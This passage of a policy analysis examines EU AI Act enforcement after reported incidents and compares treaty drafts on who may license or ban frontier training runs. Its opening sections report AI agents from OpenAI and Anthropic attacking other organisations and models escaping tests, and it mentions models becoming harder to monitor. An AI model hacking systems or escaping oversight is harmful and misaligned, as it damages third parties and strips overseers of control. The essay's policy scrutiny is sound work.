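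Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their agents' attacks on other organisations before the public knew (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission was also building its own secure facilities for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

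By October the Commission had confirmed sending requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had found that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November it asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what they had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

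It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from tests, and lawyers contest its reach, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Virkkunen replies that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

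Whether the exemption applies may depend on which model was involved. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption. But if a model was not yet on sale there, the exemption might leave the AI Office without authority over the kind of accident that hit Australia's Medicare portal.

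### Is there enough expertise?

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. About 40 people worked in its AI safety unit in September, according to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises. The Omnibus provides for adequate resources for the AI Office, including enough permanent technical experts, subject to the normal EU budget process. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

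National preparation has also been slow. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, and the Omnibus cites delays in setting them up as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In August 2026 the Commission still expected states to ensure that national bodies were properly designated and funded, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

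This supports the argument for central expertise, since one office could question dozens of companies within a month while some states were still setting up their regulators. But the office also needs enough people to check the answers. Supervision would suffer if national regulators stopped hiring AI experts because they expected the AI Office to do the work, and the AI Office was then underfunded.

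### Supervising other countries' companies

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the AI Office acts mainly as a host regulator. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those that received information requests. The Office can threaten a company's access to European customers, but its new inspection powers cover only premises in the EU, so it can't inspect a laboratory in San Francisco unannounced.

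A host regulator has less reason to protect these companies, but it may fear retaliation from their governments. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the new powers could worsen already tense relations between the Commission and large American technology companies. The New York Times found that the Commission's leaders hadn't decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because of the economic and geopolitical harm if other countries didn't follow. Fear of retaliation could therefore lead a regulator to enforce the rules leniently even when it has no national champion to protect.

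Most EU states also gave up very little by accepting central supervision. Poland and Portugal had no frontier developer to protect, and the alternative might have been a lead regulator in Ireland, as with data protection. France gave up more, because its government wants Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose models, to succeed. The agreement of states that gave up little doesn't suggest that the United States or China would hand supervision of their own leading companies to an international body.

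### Lobbying over the model rules

France and Germany tried to protect their developers when the EU was writing the rules. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, they and Italy opposed binding duties on the models themselves and wanted developers to follow codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Germany had a well-known developer at the time, Aleph Alpha.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, alleged that European start-ups had used their political contacts to weaken the law, and that this also helped large American companies. The criticism grew in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft a few weeks after EU governments had approved the final text. Some members of the European Parliament felt that Mistral's appeals to European independence had misled them.

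The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than models, because the same model can write a poem or reject a job applicant. Mistral made a similar case for regulating products. Supporters of this view also feared that duties on models would hurt small European developers more than rich American ones. That concern is reasonable, since a company with 50 employees can't easily afford a large compliance department. But regulating only uses or products doesn't address every danger. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the risk exists before anyone turns the model into a product.

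American companies lobbied too. In a 2022 document, OpenAI told EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 weren't high-risk in themselves. After Time magazine published the document in 2023, the company said policymakers had asked for its comments.

The final law was a compromise. It made the duties on models binding, but the strictest ones normally apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of less powerful open-source models can also skip some of the documentation. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The Commission refused to delay the model rules, although the Omnibus later postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

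It's hard to prove that lobbying caused any of these decisions, since officials could have reached them for good reasons. But the governments' position in 2023 is consistent with the concern that states will favour their own leading companies. Moving supervision to a central office doesn't stop states from being tempted to do this if they help write the standards that the office enforces. The AI Office isn't fully separate from industrial policy either, because it belongs to the Commission, which also promotes European AI companies, much as Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

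Mistral is therefore a better test of favouritism than OpenAI. It signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*), so the AI Office can hold it to the same commitments. If a Mistral model and a foreign one had similar test results, and the AI Office demanded stronger safeguards only from the foreign developer, that would be good evidence of bias. Outsiders can't make this comparison yet, because the Commission hasn't published a list of the companies it questioned in August, or their answers.

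## How do published AI treaty drafts divide the decision?

The EU's AI Act lets a developer release a frontier model without anyone's permission. Most published drafts of an AI treaty are stricter and would either require approval before training starts or ban the largest training runs. Researchers and campaigners wrote these drafts, so they don't show what governments would accept. But some specify who would receive a developer's application, who could refuse a training run and who could overrule the refusal.

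Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wrote the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until it is safe to do so. Miotti (2023) proposes a shorter treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban large training runs and leave smaller ones to national law. Miotti also co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a longer plan that relies on national licensing regulators. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, explains how such regulators could work.

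*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and adds a new one, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The earlier proposals that would create a joint international laboratory include Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC, 2023) and the Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others.

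In the table, "open" means the draft leaves the point unsettled. The last column is based on Scholefield and colleagues' review, and a dash marks a point the review doesn't cover.

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | ControlAI | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | TAISC and Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds (FLOP) | approval above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | national rules above 10²¹, ban above 10²⁴ | licence above 10²⁵ | safety institutes choose | TAISC: joint laboratory above 10²³, ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵; Framework Convention: levels of risk |
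| Receives the application | international technical body, from the state | home state | national regulator | safety institutes | nobody, for models reserved to the laboratory |
| Examines | technical body, US and Chinese inspectors | home state | national regulator | safety institutes, private auditors | — |
| Can refuse | technical body, either inspector | home state | national regulator | open | the treaty itself, for everyone but the laboratory |
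| Can pause | technical body | home state | national safety board | states, if the institutes find unacceptable risk | — |
| Enforces | each state, then other members | each state | national regulator | each state | — |
| Can veto the body | United States or China | no body yet | no international body | open | — |

The drafts differ on whether a company could train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the amount Scher and colleagues report for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues would ban the run, as would Miotti. Under TAISC, only the joint laboratory could do it. ControlAI's regulator wouldn't require a training licence for it.

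### Two foreign signatures

MIRI's draft requires states to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Developers need no approval for training runs up to 10²² FLOP. Licensing therefore applies only between these limits, to models well below today's frontier.

Take a British hospital group that wants to train a medical model with 3 × 10²² FLOP.

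1. The British government reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body before it starts. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation.
2. The Technical Body's staff examine this material under supervision. They may deny the run if they don't get enough access to the data.
3. An American and a Chinese inspector go to the training facility. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must agree in writing. Either may withhold approval or demand changes.
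4. During training, the Technical Body may ask for saved copies of the unfinished model. It can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

The director-general of the Technical Body could spare the hospital some of this, because the draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology. These exceptions can include a presumption of approval.

This is dual-key approval in which both approvals come from foreign parties. It also gives outsiders far more access than jurisdictional certification would, since certification keeps international inspectors out of the laboratories. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak secrets. Their draft requires access logs and protection against copying, and it bars inspectors from taking away data or storage devices, but a hospital would still have to show patient records to foreign officials.

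A home regulator can't approve a dangerous run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP without the inspectors' agreement. But Article IV doesn't limit the grounds on which the inspectors may refuse or set a deadline for their answer, so either country could block all the other's runs in this range.

### Who controls the Technical Body?

The Technical Body answers to an Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. Either can veto any decision by the Technical Body. The Council can make new decisions only if all its members agree. The director-general may change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

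The veto leaves a gap once training has begun. Suppose the US government favours a risky American run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It needs the Chinese inspector's signature to start the run, because the veto covers the Technical Body's decisions and the inspector represents China. But if the Technical Body later orders a pause, the United States can veto the order. Article IV doesn't settle whether the Chinese inspector could then withdraw approval. Britain, which isn't on the Council, couldn't veto a pause in the hospital's run. Letting an inspector withdraw approval during training could close the gap.

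Other states have much less power. Britain can stop the hospital's run by refusing to report it, but can't approve it. It has no inspector at American or Chinese training sites and no vote on the Council. The Council may invite other states to its discussions and show them sensitive information, and it may admit new members if both existing members agree. A state that stays out of the agreement loses access to large numbers of AI chips, so it may join even if it dislikes these terms.

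Third countries would also have little protection if the two powers traded favours, with the United States approving a Chinese training run in return for Chinese approval of an American one. The director-general can authorise exceptions above 10²⁴ FLOP for activities judged safe, and only Council members can veto them. Rivalry between the United States and China makes such trades less likely, but people in Barbados or Australia whom a model might harm would have no representative when the decision is made.

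Scher and colleagues defend the small Council as realistic. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, and a body with few decision-makers can change its rules faster. Each power could also rely on its own inspectors instead of trusting an international staff. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

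*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of MIRI's wording but gives other states more influence. Its council has 15 seats. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each hold one, and the treaty's members elect the other ten. Most decisions need a simple majority, and no member has a veto. The quorum is ten, so six votes could confirm a stricter FLOP threshold over American and Chinese objections. This is fairer to other countries, but it makes the treaty harder for the United States and China to accept, and their participation matters most.

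### Why ban a run instead of examining it?

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to make advanced AI share human values. If they are right, having a second body examine the most capable models would add little, because both bodies would miss the same dangers. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) similarly argues that testing before release is far from sufficient, because companies are trying to build systems that could pursue their own objectives without human control.

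A ban also leaves a lenient regulator less to decide. Officials can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, but a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP breaks a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP however good the safeguards are. A government that wanted to help its national champion would have to hide the run or miscount its FLOP.

MIRI's draft makes large runs hard to hide. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips must be in a facility that the state has declared. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find undeclared data centres with the power of around 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that speed, a run of 10²³ FLOP would take 73 days. It would need approval, but the developer could use chips that nobody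 has to declare, and a lenient state could ignore it.

The drafts count training computation differently. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with less precise numbers that have fewer bits. Read literally, Miotti's ban could therefore miss most of the computation in a modern training run. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

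Better algorithms are a bigger problem for any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After *t* years, a run that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need

10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ.

The compute needed to train the same model would fall to 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years, and a developer could then train it without any approval. The director-general could lower the thresholds, but each reduction would bring smaller computers under inspection, and the drafters don't want to monitor people's home computers. They would therefore ban research that makes frontier AI more efficient or more capable, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would enforce this ban partly through the approved list of training techniques, while interviews and protected whistleblowers could reveal secret work.

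Miotti's draft has no research ban, but it would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. That is better than leaving them fixed, but any member that disliked a lower limit could slow the talks, and the draft doesn't set a voting rule for the meeting.

### Leaving approvals to the home state

Miotti's draft treaty gives the home state almost complete control over models below its ban threshold. States must regulate models between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP and make developers show that they follow suitable safeguards. The treaty lists outside audits and protection against theft only as examples of these safeguards, so a lenient regulator could accept weak evidence from every applicant without clearly breaking a rule.

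The treaty only commits its members to negotiate in good faith about creating an international agency and about letting independent evaluators investigate inside their borders. Until they agree, they report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a resolution against their own developers. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, and a member could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

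It requires each state to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan, and to show that it can quickly stop a training run or withdraw access to a model. This duty would be useful in any licensing system, because a failed test would reveal the problem before an accident did.

The ban may be too broad. It covers possession and use as well as training, so it would apply to existing models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 of these in mid-2025. They consider a ban on using these models impossible to enforce because anyone can download many of them, so they would restrict only further training.

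ControlAI's plan also leaves the decision to the home state, but it describes the licensing process in more detail. Countries would turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators that grant three kinds of licence.

- A training licence is necessary above 10²⁵ FLOP. The applicant must explain how it will reduce the risks and shut the system down if they become unacceptable.
- A compute licence covers data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Their owners must track the hardware and know who their customers are.
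- An application licence covers products that developers build on a licensed model. Approval is automatic if the product doesn't make the model significantly more capable.

Licensing data centres makes the training licence harder to evade. A data centre at the licensing limit, with the computing power of about 100 H100s, would need 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁷ FLOP/s = 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years at full speed, to reach the threshold for a training licence. The regulator would therefore know about a data centre long before it was large enough to complete such a run in a few months.

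Under this plan, a national safety board could order a developer to shut down a model, and the regulator could withdraw licences, delete AI systems and pursue criminal charges. But licences would not need foreign approval, and no foreign authority could appeal against one. If the home government appointed a friendly board, other states would have no remedy unless they added an outside check used in other fields, such as a right to refuse to recognise a licence.

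### A joint laboratory

TAISC and the Framework Convention would both bar private companies from developing the most capable permitted models. Under TAISC, according to Scholefield and colleagues, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory would also research AI safety. Under the Framework Convention, which uses levels of risk instead, an international laboratory would develop models above a "tolerable" level, and states would prohibit those with an "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls existed.

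This removes the usual reason for a lenient approval, because no country would have its own company training such models. But somebody would still have to decide whether the laboratory's next training run was safe. The member states would have paid for the laboratory and would want results, so they might be as lenient with it as a government is with its own leading company. A separate body should examine the laboratory's plans, and that body's budget shouldn't depend on the laboratory's success.

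The Framework Convention also needs someone to judge which risks are tolerable. In a framework convention, states usually agree on broad duties first and add the details in later agreements called protocols. Legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas see this as a strength because states can make firm promises where they have enough knowledge and political support, and looser ones elsewhere. They recommend listing the protocols in advance, with timelines for negotiating them. Cass-Beggs and others list nine possible protocols. But if the parties can't agree on who measures the risk, each home state could call its own developer's models tolerable and keep them out of the laboratory.

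### A network of national institutes

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply to companies and governments, including armed forces, and would not exempt a joint laboratory. National AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold and test models above it during development, with access to the models' internal workings. Accredited private auditors could check each developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the treaty's member states would have to make sure that development paused.

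The paper describes the network as having "authority to pause development", but its list of provisions makes states responsible for carrying out the pause. It doesn't specify how the institutes would reach a decision. Suppose ten institutes consider an American model, and seven find the risk unacceptable while the American institute disagrees. If a majority decides, the United States must stop its developer. If the American institute decides, the other nine can only offer advice, and the treaty does little more to prevent a lenient approval than peer review would.

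Secrecy would probably give each institute an advantage in testing models from its own country. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Marta Ziosi and others, who expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results. An American institute would supply most of the evidence on American models, so political pressure on it could affect the other institutes' judgment. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues' paper appeared in 2025, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The treaty would have to specify which of them could represent China.

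The treaty's two tests for a pause don't quite match either. The institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states have to pause development only if the institutes determine that it does. Evaluators will often be unsure. The UK's institute, for example, has acknowledged that current evaluations can't certify a system as safe. If the result is uncertain, the developer should stop under the first test but may continue under the second. A government that wants a model approved will prefer the second test, so the treaty should put the burden of proof on the developer.

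### Is one authority too much power?

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to licensing even by a single national agency. He argues that AI's risks are too varied for one body to handle, that a licensing agency would face pressure from both the industry and its opponents, and that it would have too much power over a technology that so many people use.

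The first objection applies only weakly to MIRI's draft, because its inspectors mostly count computation and check the list of permitted techniques, and don't have to predict every use of a model. The objection about power is stronger. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, a much greater concentration of power. They suggest limiting officials' authority, making their work more transparent and having several countries share control. But a Council of two governments would do little to protect everyone else, so this reply fits the 15-member council better.

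Other critics doubt that governments will sign any such treaty soon. Scholefield and colleagues describe a group of researchers who consider a new treaty impractical because states are rivals and ratification is slow. These researchers would instead strengthen existing organisations and voluntary standards. Voluntary standards could prepare the way for binding ones, but they give nobody the power to refuse a training run.

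At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the American president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. The column proposes combining binding national law with agreed thresholds for testing, and limiting international inspections to the most capable systems. This would leave most decisions to national governments, but it would still need Chinese participation because people across Asia, Africa and Latin America already use China's downloadable models.

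A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, is more hopeful about speed, noting that governments created the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering. The official also notes that the 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax unravelled after President Trump withdrew the United States, so a quick agreement may not last.

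Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This would help inspectors under any of these divisions of the licensing decision, although an audit can't make a state comply with a refusal.

The Indian Express reports that the United States and China have so far agreed only to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold further talks. This resembles the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, which starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. Letting each country's inspectors refuse the other's training runs would come much later.
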